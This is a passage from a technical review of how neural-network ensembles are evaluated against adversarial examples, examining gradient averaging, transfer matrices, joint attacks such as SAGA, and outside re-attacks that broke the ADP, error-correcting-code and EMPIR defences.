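Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients point towards different local maxima of the loss and block each other in later iterations. This fits the FGSM results, since a one-step attack has no later iterations. It also fits the BIM settings, which make any such conflict unusually damaging to the attack.

Eight steps of 0.0025 add up to exactly 0.02, the bound, so the attack only just satisfies the reach rule. If one step goes in the opposite direction, the pixel ends only 0.015 from its original value. If each step were equally likely to go in either direction, a pixel would end about 0.0055 from its original value on average, roughly a quarter of the bound. The MNIST settings have the same fault, since eight steps of 0.025 add up to exactly the bound of 0.2.

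The single-member attack used the same steps, so limited reach alone can't explain the reversal. But the average of ten gradients is probably less stable. Where the members' gradients for a pixel have opposite signs and mostly cancel, a slight change to the image can flip the sign of the average. If so, the average-gradient attack in effect searched a smaller region than the single-member attack. FGSM doesn't have this problem because its single step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the allowed range.

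A simple test would be to rerun BIM with the same bound and 40 steps instead of eight. If the average gradient then gave the lower accuracy, too few steps would explain the conflict. Strauss and colleagues used one BIM setting per dataset, so their results can't separate the two causes.

The idea that gradients cancel has some theoretical support. Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of many networks drawn from a probability distribution over weights. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) proved that, as the data and the size of the networks grow without limit, the members' loss gradients average to zero at almost every point of the data distribution. But this result applies to unaltered images, where FGSM computes its gradient, and there the average gradient worked better than a single member's. Partial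 cancellation wouldn't hurt FGSM much anyway, because the attack keeps only the gradient's sign. If blocking did occur among the ten small networks, it must have happened after the first step.

### What happens with more steps

A later experiment shows how much a joint attack on ordinary networks can depend on the number of steps. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, trained large CIFAR-10 networks singly and in ensembles that average probabilities, and attacked each ensemble as one model with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255. For a network and a pair of networks without adversarial training, accuracy was:

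| Attack | One network | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 steps | 57% | 65% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 9% | 38% |
| Examples computed on two other networks | 26% | 22% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 4% | 2% |

The PGD here uses the Adam optimizer. Grefenstette and colleagues used the checkpoint of each model that did best against a five-step attack, which probably inflates the first row. In the second and third rows, a direct 20-step attack was much stronger than transferred examples against the single network but weaker against the pair, even though the transferred examples came from networks outside the pair. The direct attack was also weaker against an ordinary ensemble of four, which had 43% accuracy under the direct attack and 24% under the transferred one.

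The pair's apparent robustness disappeared when the direct attack ran for 500 steps. The attack therefore had a usable gradient but made slow progress, and a short run would have made the pair look fairly robust. Something similar probably happened to the average-gradient BIM attack on the ten small networks, though the architectures, the bound and the way of forming the gradient all differ.

Results are similar for attacks meant to transfer to unseen models. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that, when iterations are limited, attacking several models one after another is more efficient than attacking them in parallel. Among the parallel methods, averaging logits worked best, followed by averaging probabilities and then averaging losses.

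### Is averaging the gradients a bad idea in itself?

For the true-class probabilities $p_i$ of $n$ members,

$$-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i p_i\Big)\le\frac1n\sum_i(-\log p_i).$$

The left side is the cross-entropy of an ensemble that averages probabilities, and an attack that follows the average gradient raises the right side. The extra weight on members that are already wrong can therefore be wasted. If one member out of ten has a loss of 5, raising it to 15 adds 1 to the average loss but lowers the ensemble's probability for the true class by less than 0.001.

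For this reason Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction. They re-examined the MNIST experiments of Carbone and colleagues, who had averaged gradients and reported 96.0% accuracy under FGSM and 97.0% under 40-step PGD. After corrections, the figures were 11.6% and 2.2%. Averaging the gradients was one of three faults. The code also applied the softmax twice, and large logits caused a numerical overflow that set the gradient to zero for many images. The 95-point drop under PGD therefore doesn't measure the effect of averaging alone.

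Feng and colleagues also corrected an evaluation that had taken its gradient from one randomly selected network. Using the gradient of the average prediction and more standard attack settings lowered accuracy under FGSM from 25.3% to 8.6% on MNIST at a bound of 0.3. As expected, the joint attack was stronger than the single-network attack. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, likewise found averaged gradients "not very effective" compared with the gradient of the loss on the averaged logits. They had trained four networks so that attacks on one would not transfer to the others. A 20-step attack on the averaged logits, with steps totaling five times the bound, reduced each network's accuracy to 0.1% or less.

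Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, give a different account of why averaging fails. They observed that one member's gradient can be so much larger than the others that the sign of the average is nearly the same as that member's sign at every pixel. Their remedy is to take signs before averaging,

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL_i)\Big),$$

which gives each member one vote per pixel. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ this succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as the usual average, while at about 0.03 and above the other attacks came close to it.

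Domination by one member can't fully explain the reversal. If the same member determined every step, the joint attack would become a single-member attack and the two should do about equally well, but they differed by 16 points on CIFAR-10. Domination could have contributed if the dominant member changed from one step to the next, because the signs would change too and the pixels would again fall short of the bound.

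Grefenstette and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained ensemble by following the members' average loss, the highest loss, or the loss of one member chosen at random at each step. The average worked best, but it beat the random choice only slightly and only with enough iterations. Their loss was the margin between logits, which doesn't give extra weight to members that are already wrong, so the result doesn't carry over directly to averaged cross-entropy. For the ten small networks, the small number of steps and the choice of loss probably both mattered.

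### Reading the lower of two figures

The FGSM and BIM rows can't be used to rank the two attacks on the ensemble, because FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and BIM by only 0.02. With the average gradient, FGSM left 33.0% accuracy and BIM left 68.3%. Every image within 0.02 of the original is also within 0.03, so a BIM result is also a valid upper bound on robust accuracy at 0.03, but an FGSM result doesn't provide one at 0.02. BIM did find more errors in the attacked member despite its smaller bound, leaving it with 11.9% accuracy, compared with 17.8% under FGSM.

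At a bound of 0.02, then, the better of the two figures for the ensemble is 52.3%. This is a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but it isn't the per-image worst case over the two attacks, which could be much lower. The single-member attack left the ensemble wrong on 47.7% of the images and the average gradient left it wrong on 31.7%. Assume that both groups contain the 15.5% that the ensemble gets wrong without any attack. The attacks then added 32.2 and 16.2 points of new errors:

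| Overlap between the new errors | Ensemble wrong under at least one attack | Per-image worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| None | 63.9% | 36.1% |

The published averages are consistent with any value from 36.1% to 52.3%, and for FGSM with any value from zero to 33.0%. Only the image-by-image results could narrow these ranges.

The gap can grow with the number of attacks. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) points out that the highest error rate in a list of attacks can understate the true worst-case error rate by nearly 100 percentage points. For example, if the attack on each of ten members caused errors on a different tenth of the images, accuracy would be 90% under each attack, but no image would be classified correctly under all ten.

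A stronger attack on one member would probably also have lowered the 52.3%. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seeds and ran PGD for 40 steps with a bound of 8/255. Among images that both networks in a pair classified correctly before the attack, about 90% of the adversarial examples transferred from one ResNet-18 to another, and 59% from one VGG-11 to another. Different starting weights alone evidently give little protection for some architectures.

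### Four networks trained as one

The best ensemble in *Strength in Numbers* had four members, and Grefenstette and colleagues trained it adversarially as a single model. At each training step they attacked the averaged prediction with seven steps of BIM and then updated all four members to improve that average. Afterwards they attacked each member alone, and the ensemble jointly, with PGD on the margin loss. They kept doubling the number of iterations until accuracy stopped falling, which happened at about 100. The last column below is the second divided by the first:

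| | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% | 54% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% | 55% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% | 56% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% | 48% |
| Ensemble, averaging probabilities | 87.6% | 49.7% | 57% |
| Same members, averaging logits | 86.4% | 48.7% | 56% |

The member scores understate this ensemble, whose robust accuracy is about 6 points above that of its best member and more than double that of its worst. Most of the difference exists before any attack, because the ensemble classifies more unaltered images correctly. Training rewarded the average and never required a member to do well alone, so the fourth member gets half the unaltered images wrong. Under attack, each member still correctly classifies about half of the images it originally got right, and the ensemble only a slightly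 larger share.

Grefenstette and colleagues suggest a further reason, which they did not test. A member may be more confident on the images where it is robust, so its correct answers would carry more weight in the average than its mistakes. The attacker's task also differs between the rows. An attacker targeting one member can ignore the other three, while a joint attacker must find one image that fools the average of all four.

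Training the members together improved robustness. Under 500 steps of PGD, a pair of networks trained adversarially as one model had 52% accuracy, compared with 47% for a pair trained separately. One larger network with about as many parameters as the pair also had 47%, and a single network of the original size had 44%.

The 48.7% in the last row of the table was measured on a slightly different classifier from the one Grefenstette and colleagues trained. They were concerned that the members' softmax functions might mask the gradient, so they kept the weights but averaged logits instead of probabilities, which let them attack exactly the function that makes the prediction. They argue that if this attack was nearly optimal, the original ensemble's true robust accuracy is unlikely to be much below 48.7%. That is a reasonable guess, but combining the members differently can change which images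 are vulnerable.

Both figures remain upper bounds. A plateau after 100 iterations shows that running this attack longer would make little difference, but a different attack might still lower the figures. For the original ensemble, 20 steps of PGD through the softmax had left 52%, and changing the loss and running the attack longer lowered that to 49.7%. Grefenstette and colleagues say they cannot rule out a stronger adversary. Scionis and colleagues raise the same problem with current collections of attacks, which give no evidence of how far their result is from the worst case.

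## Pairs of networks: low transfer and the joint attack

Member scores and an ensemble score don't reveal how each member does on examples computed against the others. A transfer matrix records this. If $A_i$ is an attack computed on member $i$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is member $j$'s accuracy on the resulting images:

$$R_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[f_j(A_i(x_k))=y_k\big].$$

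The diagonal entries are the member scores. High off-diagonal entries mean that examples rarely transfer, which makes it tempting to conclude that the ensemble is robust. Two toy pairs from the first section show why this doesn't follow. One has margins $1+10a$ and $1+10b$, the other has margins $1+10a$ and $1-10a$, and the attacker can change $a$ and $b$ by up to 0.15. In both pairs, an attack on either member fools that member and leaves the other right, so both have this matrix:

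| | Scored on member 1 | Scored on member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on member 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Attack on member 2 | 100% | 0% |

Yet if the ensemble averages the margins, its worst-case accuracy is 0% for the first pair and 100% for the second.

A matrix need not be symmetric either. Ravikumar and colleagues found that examples computed on VGG networks fool ResNets more often than the reverse.

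### A transfer score that ranked the pairs backwards

*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) trains pairs of CIFAR-10 networks in four ways, all using adversarial training, and averages each pair's probabilities. The first treats the pair as a single model. The second, ADP, also pushes the members' probabilities for the wrong classes apart to reduce transfer. The third is the paper's own method, which trains each member on adversarial examples computed on itself and on its partner. If a member classifies its partner's example correctly, training reinforces that answer; if not, training pushes its prediction towards uniform so that it won't outweigh the partner in the average. The fourth is the same method without the partner's examples.

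They attacked with PGD, using 20 steps of 2/255 and an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, and summarized transfer with the score

$$T=(R_{12}-R_{11})+(R_{21}-R_{22}).$$

Each bracket is the accuracy gap between the member that receives the examples and the member they were computed on, so a higher $T$ means less transfer. Bui and colleagues give the off-diagonal entries only through $T$, but their average follows from it:

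| Training | Diagonal entries | Average off-diagonal entry | $T$ | Ensemble, attacked jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 31.0%, 33.1% | 61.7% | 59.3 | 42.9% |
| Own examples only | 40.3%, 40.5% | 58.5% | 36.1 | 43.3% |
| Own and partner's examples | 41.7%, 41.4% | 58.4% | 33.7 | 45.5% |

The pair trained as a single model had the highest score, 65.5, and the lowest ensemble accuracy, 40.7%. Ranking the four pairs by $T$ gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by robustness. Bui and colleagues conclude that reducing transfer isn't enough to make an ensemble robust.

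The conclusion is right, but $T$ makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. A pair gets a high $T$ if its members resist transferred examples or if they do badly under direct attack. ADP's score is 25.6 points higher than the best pair's, and 19.0 of those points come from its lower diagonal entries, because its members did much worse under direct attack. Only 6.6 points come from the off-diagonal entries, where its members were a little better at resisting each other's examples.

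The joint attack sheds more light on the difference between the two pairs:

| After the joint attack | ADP | Own and partner's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both members right | 25.7% | 39.9% |
| One member right | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| Both members wrong | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Ensemble right | 42.9% | 45.5% |

The share of images on which the attack fooled both members was the same for the two pairs, despite their very different values of $T$. The pairs differ in how often one wrong member outweighed a right one. This happened on 7.6% of the images for ADP and on 5.0% for the other pair, assuming that the average is wrong whenever both members are.

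Bui and colleagues also suggest that an ensemble can't be secure against white-box attacks unless its members are robust to direct attacks. This is false in general, since the toy pair with margins $1+10a$ and $1-10a$ is a counterexample. It may still be a fair guide for networks trained on the same data, whose weaknesses are unlikely to cancel out so exactly.

The PGD figures were also too high. Under AutoAttack on 1,000 images, a pair of small convolutional networks trained with ADP kept 24.4% accuracy, and a pair trained with Bui and colleagues' full method kept 29.9%. A single adversarially trained network kept 25.1%, so the ADP pair had no advantage over one network.

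Selecting members for low transfer can help somewhat. Ravikumar and colleagues averaged transfer in both directions for each pair of candidates and built majority-vote ensembles from the networks with the lowest values. One ensemble combined an ordinary network with two whose inputs they reduced to one and two bits per colour channel. Under a joint attack with a bound of 0.01, it was 8.43 times as robust as the ordinary network, but only 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit network, so most of the improvement came from the coarser input. The true figures may be lower, because rounding the input also blocks gradients and the attack had to use an approximation instead.

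### A transformer and a convolutional network

Members with different architectures may be more likely to have separate weaknesses. A convolutional network processes an image with small local filters, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to relate every patch to every other. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) paired the transformer ViT-L-16 with a large convolutional network from the Big Transfer (BiT) family. Neither network had adversarial training.

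Neither member was robust alone. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack and APGD each reduced both networks' accuracy to 0%. FGSM left the transformer at 56.3% and the convolutional network at 85.2%, so the one-step attack again overstated robustness.

For the transfer tests, Mahmood and colleagues used 1,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and MIM, a version of BIM with momentum, and kept the attack that transferred best. They report success rates, which correspond to these off-diagonal accuracies:

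| Examples computed on | Scored on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Convolutional network | 55.3% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Convolutional network | Transformer | 86.3% | 73.7% | 86.5% |

Transfer within a family was usually much higher. On CIFAR-10, 88.9% of the examples computed on a smaller transformer fooled ViT-L-16. But on ImageNet, examples computed on either of two BiT networks fooled the other only about a quarter of the time.

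In the table, transformer examples also fool the convolutional network more often than the reverse. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports the same asymmetry for attacks that use no gradients, and suggests that these attacks mostly disturb local features, to which transformers are less sensitive.

Mahmood and colleagues combined the pair by drawing one member at random for each input. They decided against majority voting because an attacker needn't fool every member, and against unanimity because it rejects too many unaltered images. When examples are computed against only one member, the low transfer rates seem to give the pair some robustness. On ImageNet, an attack on the transformer always fools the transformer and fools the convolutional network 26.3% of the time. The average success rate is 63.15%, which leaves the pair with 36.85% accuracy,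 compared with zero for the transformer alone. Mahmood and colleagues warn that this calculation is misleading because it leaves out examples computed against both members.

### The Self-Attention Gradient Attack

Their joint attack, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), starts at the original image and takes repeated sign steps along a blend of both gradients:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(w_C\nabla_x L_C+w_V\,\phi\odot\nabla_x L_V\big).$$

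Here $C$ is the convolutional network, $V$ is the transformer, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker chooses the weights $w_C$ and $w_V$ in advance and keeps them fixed. The map $\phi$ estimates how much attention the transformer pays to each part of the image:

$$\phi=\Big(\prod_{l}\sum_{h}\big(0.5\,W_{l,h}+0.5\,I\big)\Big)\odot x,$$

where $W_{l,h}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$. The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the connections that carry information past the attention step.

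Attention weights and pixel values are never negative, so multiplying by $\phi$ can't reverse the sign of the transformer's gradient. In an attack on the transformer alone, $\phi$ would make no difference wherever it is positive. In the blend, it matters when the two gradients have opposite signs at a pixel. It then gives the transformer more influence in regions the transformer attends to and, because the formula also multiplies by the image, less influence on dark pixels.

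Mahmood and colleagues tested SAGA on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. The next table compares the result with the estimate from attacking the transformer alone:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ bound, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Accuracy estimated from the transformer attack | 27.7% | 25.0% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy under SAGA | 26.0% | 15.6% | 8.2% |

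The joint attack made a large difference on ImageNet but hardly any on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet bound is about four times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses, so the 8.2% isn't comparable with leaderboard figures. SAGA succeeded more often than a plain sum of the gradients on all three datasets, but that sum left out both the weights and the attention map, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. A stronger joint attack might lower the 26.0% on CIFAR-10 considerably.

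### What a failed transfer leaves open

Low off-diagonal accuracies prove that the members share weaknesses, because each successful transfer produces an image that fools both members. High accuracies don't rule out shared weaknesses, since for each test image an off-diagonal entry depends only on the one changed image that the attack on member $i$ returned. If member $j$ classifies that image correctly, the example failed to transfer, but the allowed set may still contain another image that fools both members, which an attack on one member doesn't search for.

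SAGA's success rates show how many common examples the transfer tests missed. With two members and a random draw, the success rate $r$ is the share of images on which both members are wrong plus half the share on which only one is. Both must therefore be wrong on at least $2r-1$ of the images:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer examples that also fooled the convolutional network | 44.7% | 50.0% | 26.3% |
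| Images on which SAGA fooled both, at least | 48.0% | 68.8% | 83.6% |

On ImageNet, common adversarial examples existed for more than four images in five, although about one in four transferred in the better direction.

An adversarial example that fools both members may not fool an ensemble that averages their logits, because the members may choose different wrong classes. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the logits are 2, 3 and 0 in one member and 2, 0 and 3 in the other. Both members are wrong, but the averaged logits are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the ensemble is right.

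Transfer rates also depend on the attack. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) raised transfer from transformers by attacking predictions taken after every block instead of only the last. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) did so by ignoring gradients through the attention units and changing only some patches at each step. It found that examples can transfer even between very different architectures. The low transfer between the two members is therefore partly due to the standard attacks that Mahmood and colleagues used.

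A transfer matrix can still help an attacker choose a target. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied ensembles whose members each see the image after a different transformation, such as a shift or a rotation. They attacked each member on 100 images, picked the one whose examples left the others with the lowest accuracy, and used it for the full attack. This reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average with PGD, but had little effect with the Carlini-Wagner attack or DeepFool, another minimum-distance attack. Combining image changes computed for every member lowered accuracy to about 70% with Carlini-Wagner and 20% with DeepFool.

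### When a transfer-only test fits

A transfer-only test is appropriate when the attacker can't obtain the members' weights. Mahmood and colleagues gave such an attacker the whole CIFAR-10 training set and the ability to query the randomly drawn pair. The attacker trained a small transformer, ViT-B-32, on the pair's outputs and used it to compute adversarial examples. The pair's accuracy on these examples was 57%, 26.2 points higher than a single model's.

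Their own transfer results suggest that 57% is too high. Examples computed on an ordinarily trained ViT-B-32 fooled the pair's transformer 75.5% of the time and its convolutional network 62.0% of the time, so a network picked at random from the pair would be right only about 31% of the time. The comparison is rough, because each rate comes from a different set of images and from the best of three attacks, but the gap is large. An attacker using the ViT-B-32 would even lower accuracy more than one who had the convolutional network's weights and attacked only that network, which would leave accuracy at about 43%.

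The choice of source can matter even more for adversarially trained ensembles. Bui and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an undefended pair and tested them on three of their defended pairs. Accuracy was 74.5% to 76.2%, about the same as without any attack, but it was 40.7% to 45.5% when the defended pairs were attacked directly. An evaluator who used only the undefended source would have judged the defences almost perfect.

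Transfer-only tests remain common in network intrusion detection, where an intruder usually can't inspect the detector. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* computed eight attacks on one small neural network and scored them on fifteen detectors. It also scored them on ensembles that included the attacked network, which makes this a single-member attack. The success rate, meaning the share of altered malicious records that pass as normal traffic, was 60% for a majority vote, 55% for averaged probabilities and 52% for a trained combination rule, compared with an average of 56% for the individual detectors. Against these ensembles, PGD succeeded 98% of the time and an $\ell_\infty$ version of Carlini-Wagner only 9%, so testing with Carlini-Wagner alone would have greatly overstated their robustness.

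An adversarially trained ensemble in the same study cut the average success rate to 0.03. Its training data included examples of the same eight attacks, computed on the same small network, and none of the attacks targeted the new ensemble directly. The result therefore applies to an intruder who relies on that network and can't adapt to the defence, and the study's claims cover only transferred attacks. The ensemble consists of decision trees, which have no useful gradients for PGD. But HopSkipJump, one of the eight attacks, needs only a model's decisions, so it could have been run on the ensemble directly.

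## Three published ensemble defences attacked again by outsiders

A joint attack can also leave measured accuracy far too high. The authors of three ensemble defences published in 2019 and 2020 attacked their ensembles as a whole, yet reported much more robustness than outsiders later found. Tramèr and colleagues attacked all three again in their 2020 study, which covered thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. For the ensembles, the CIFAR-10 results under $\ell_\infty$ bounds were:

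| Defence | How the members combine | Accuracy reported under PGD | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training (ADP) | average of three networks' probabilities | 48.4% at $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | networks output the bits of a codeword, and the best-fitting class wins | 57.4% at 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | vote of three networks with different numerical precision | 13.55% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

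The three original evaluations had different faults. The attacks on ADP took too few steps, the error-correcting ensemble combined its outputs in a way that ruined the gradients, and the attacks on EMPIR used only some of the members' gradients.

### Ten short steps against a diverse ensemble

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced ADP, which stands for adaptive diversity promoting. It trains the members to agree on the true class but to disagree about which wrong classes are most likely. For each training image, let $u_i$ be member $i$'s probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1, and let $M$ be the matrix whose columns are these vectors. Training minimizes

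$$\sum_i L_i-\alpha H(P)-\beta\log\det(M^\top M),$$

where $L_i$ is member $i$'s cross-entropy and $H(P)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction $P$. The determinant is 1 when the vectors are at right angles to each other and 0 when two of them coincide. With three members and ten classes, each member would ideally spread its doubt over its own three wrong classes. For a picture of a dog, one member might give some probability to cat, deer and horse, and another to frog, bird and ship. An image that pushes the first member towards "cat" would then get little support from the second.

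Pang and colleagues attacked an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks with seven methods. FGSM took a single step, and BIM, PGD and MIM (BIM with momentum) each took ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. On CIFAR-10, accuracy included these figures:

| Attack | $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary ensemble | ADP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.01 | 18.5% | 46.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 23.4% | 48.4% |
| MIM | 0.01 | 23.8% | 52.1% |
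| BIM | 0.02 | 6.1% | 31.0% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 6.6% | 30.4% |
| FGSM | 0.02 | 36.5% | 61.7% |

Tramèr and colleagues point out that BIM, PGD and MIM are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too, which makes the number of attacks less impressive than it looks. They saw nothing in ADP's training that seemed likely to mask gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work if run for long enough.

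They also found it odd that BIM tended to beat PGD, since PGD differs only in its random start. The step sizes could explain this. Ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ only just satisfy the reach rule for BIM, and PGD's random start puts about half of the pixels on the wrong side of their original values, so they have further to go. Even if the gradient never changes sign, PGD moves pixels an average of only $0.75\varepsilon$ in the right direction from their original values.

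But BIM's lead was small and didn't hold everywhere. At 0.02 on CIFAR-10, PGD was slightly stronger. On MNIST at 0.15, the ADP ensemble had 73.6% accuracy under BIM and 41.0% under PGD. The two attacks differ only in their starting point, so this gap of more than 30 points is probably a better sign that they had not converged.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubted that ADP could beat adversarial training by 30.4% to 27.8% at 0.02. This objection is weaker, because the first figure is for PGD and the second for BIM. Under PGD, adversarial training was ahead, with 32.8%.

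For the new attack, they used the trained networks that Pang and colleagues had released and changed one setting at a time:

| Attack at $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, original settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| B&B attack added, 20 steps | 5% |
| B&B repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Tripling the step size caused nearly half of the drop and required no extra computation. Ten steps then covered $3\varepsilon$, enough for any pixel to cross its whole range. Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference.

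The last two rows use the B&B attack, named after Brendel and Bethge. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the original, whereas PGD starts near the original and can get stuck there. Tramèr and colleagues made the starting images with 20 steps of PGD at a bound of 0.15. An evaluator who had stopped when longer PGD runs no longer helped would have reported 10% accuracy for an ensemble whose accuracy under attack was zero.

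Pang and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose results depended heavily on the constant $c$ that weights misclassification against distance. Accuracy was 80.6% with $c=0.001$, 54.9% with $c=0.01$ and 25.6% with $c=0.1$. The choice of value would have mattered much less with a thorough search for $c$, so the first two figures in particular are poor evidence of robustness.

### Codewords and a gradient lost in decoding

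Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), gave each class a codeword of +1s and −1s. Their 32-bit ensemble shares out the bits, with each network producing a quarter of them. If $z$ holds all the raw outputs and $C_c$ is the codeword of class $c$, the class probabilities are

$$p_c=\frac{\max(s\cdot C_c,\,0)}{\sum_k\max(s\cdot C_k,\,0)},\qquad s=\tanh(z).$$

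The tanh squashes each output to between −1 and 1, and the product $s\cdot C_c$ measures how well the outputs match the codeword. Because the codewords differ in many positions, an attacker has to change many bits to change the answer. The networks also learn different tasks, which should make their errors less alike.

Verma and Swami tested their 32-bit ensemble with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 0.031. They measured 57.4% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for an adversarially trained network. They argued that gradient masking did not explain the ensemble's result, because accuracy fell quickly towards zero as the bound grew.

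Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot. It showed nearly 40% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.5$, a bound at which no classifier can beat guessing, so PGD must have missed adversarial examples. The plot was for MNIST and isn't direct evidence about the 57.4% figure for CIFAR-10, but the two ensembles used the same decoding method.

A likely cause was in the code, which applied the squashing function, combined the bits, took a logarithm and applied a softmax. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. The extra logarithm and softmax cancel out in exact arithmetic, but on a computer gradients can disappear at several of these steps.

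The squashing function, tanh, has a slope of about 0.01 when its input is 3. In 32-bit arithmetic, it rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, which makes the computed slope zero. The network therefore passes back no gradient for a bit it predicts with very high confidence.

Combining the bits can also remove whole classes from the gradient. For example, if four classes have the codewords $(1,1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$, and the squashed outputs are $(1,\,0.8,\,1,\,1)$, the dot products are 3.8, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2. The formula replaces the negative value with zero, so the third class has zero probability and contributes nothing to the gradient, even if it would be the easiest wrong answer to reach.

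The logarithm and softmax make this worse. During backpropagation, the logarithm multiplies the gradient for each wrong class by $1/p_c$, and the softmax multiplies it by $p_c$. These factors should cancel, but if $p_c$ is zero, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Adding a small constant prevents this but also stops the factors from cancelling properly.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing function and the logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. With these changes, PGD lowered the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to below 20%. They then made three more changes:

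- They targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn.
- They ran each targeted attack five times from different random starts.
- They counted an image as broken if any of the 100 steps produced an error.

Together, these changes brought accuracy below 5%, using up to 4,500 gradient steps per image. Tramèr and colleagues give no separate figure for each change.

The later study by Philippon and Gagné separates some of them. They built their own 32-bit ensemble, in which groups of four bits share most of their layers, and attacked it with 200 steps of PGD at the same bound:

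| Loss | Squashing function | Iterate scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | kept | final | 25.5% |
| Cross-entropy | kept | last successful | 18.0% |
| Cross-entropy | removed | last successful | 40.0% |
| Margin | kept | final | 14.0% |
| Margin | kept | last successful | 3.3% |
| Margin | removed | last successful | 3.6% |

The margin loss and the scoring of successful iterates both helped a lot. Removing the squashing function made almost no difference with the margin loss but made the cross-entropy attack much weaker. Without the function, the class scores can become very large, so the softmax in the loss probably saturated instead. An evaluator who removes the function to undo the masking but keeps cross-entropy may therefore get a weaker attack.

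Philippon and Gagné's decoder did not have the extra logarithm, and ordinary PGD lowered its accuracy to 25.5%. This suggests that the logarithm was much of the reason PGD was less effective against the original ensemble, although the two ensembles also used different codes and training.

### Three networks that vote

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combined one full-precision network with two that round their weights and activations (internal values) to a few bits. Low-precision networks often seem to resist attacks better but make more mistakes on unaltered images. A majority vote was meant to combine the low-precision networks' resistance with the full-precision network's accuracy.

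With two-bit rounding, an activation can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Values of 0.45 and 0.46 both round to 1/3, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around this. The attacker runs the real network forwards, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the rounding step. If that function is the identity, its slope is 1, so the attack can keep pushing the activation upwards. The network's output changes when the activation passes 0.5 and rounds to 2/3.

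How well BPDA works depends on how closely its stand-in resembles the real step, and it is best kept for steps without a usable gradient. In the SABRE evaluation, using a crude stand-in for a filter that had a usable gradient made the attack much weaker.

EMPIR's evaluation code already used a gradient approximation of this kind, so rounding wasn't the main fault. But a vote has no gradient either, so Sen and colleagues had to construct one. In all four of their attacks, they averaged the gradients of only those members that had voted for the winning class. All three members contribute when all three are right, but once the attack fools one, its gradient drops out of the average while the other two still win the vote.

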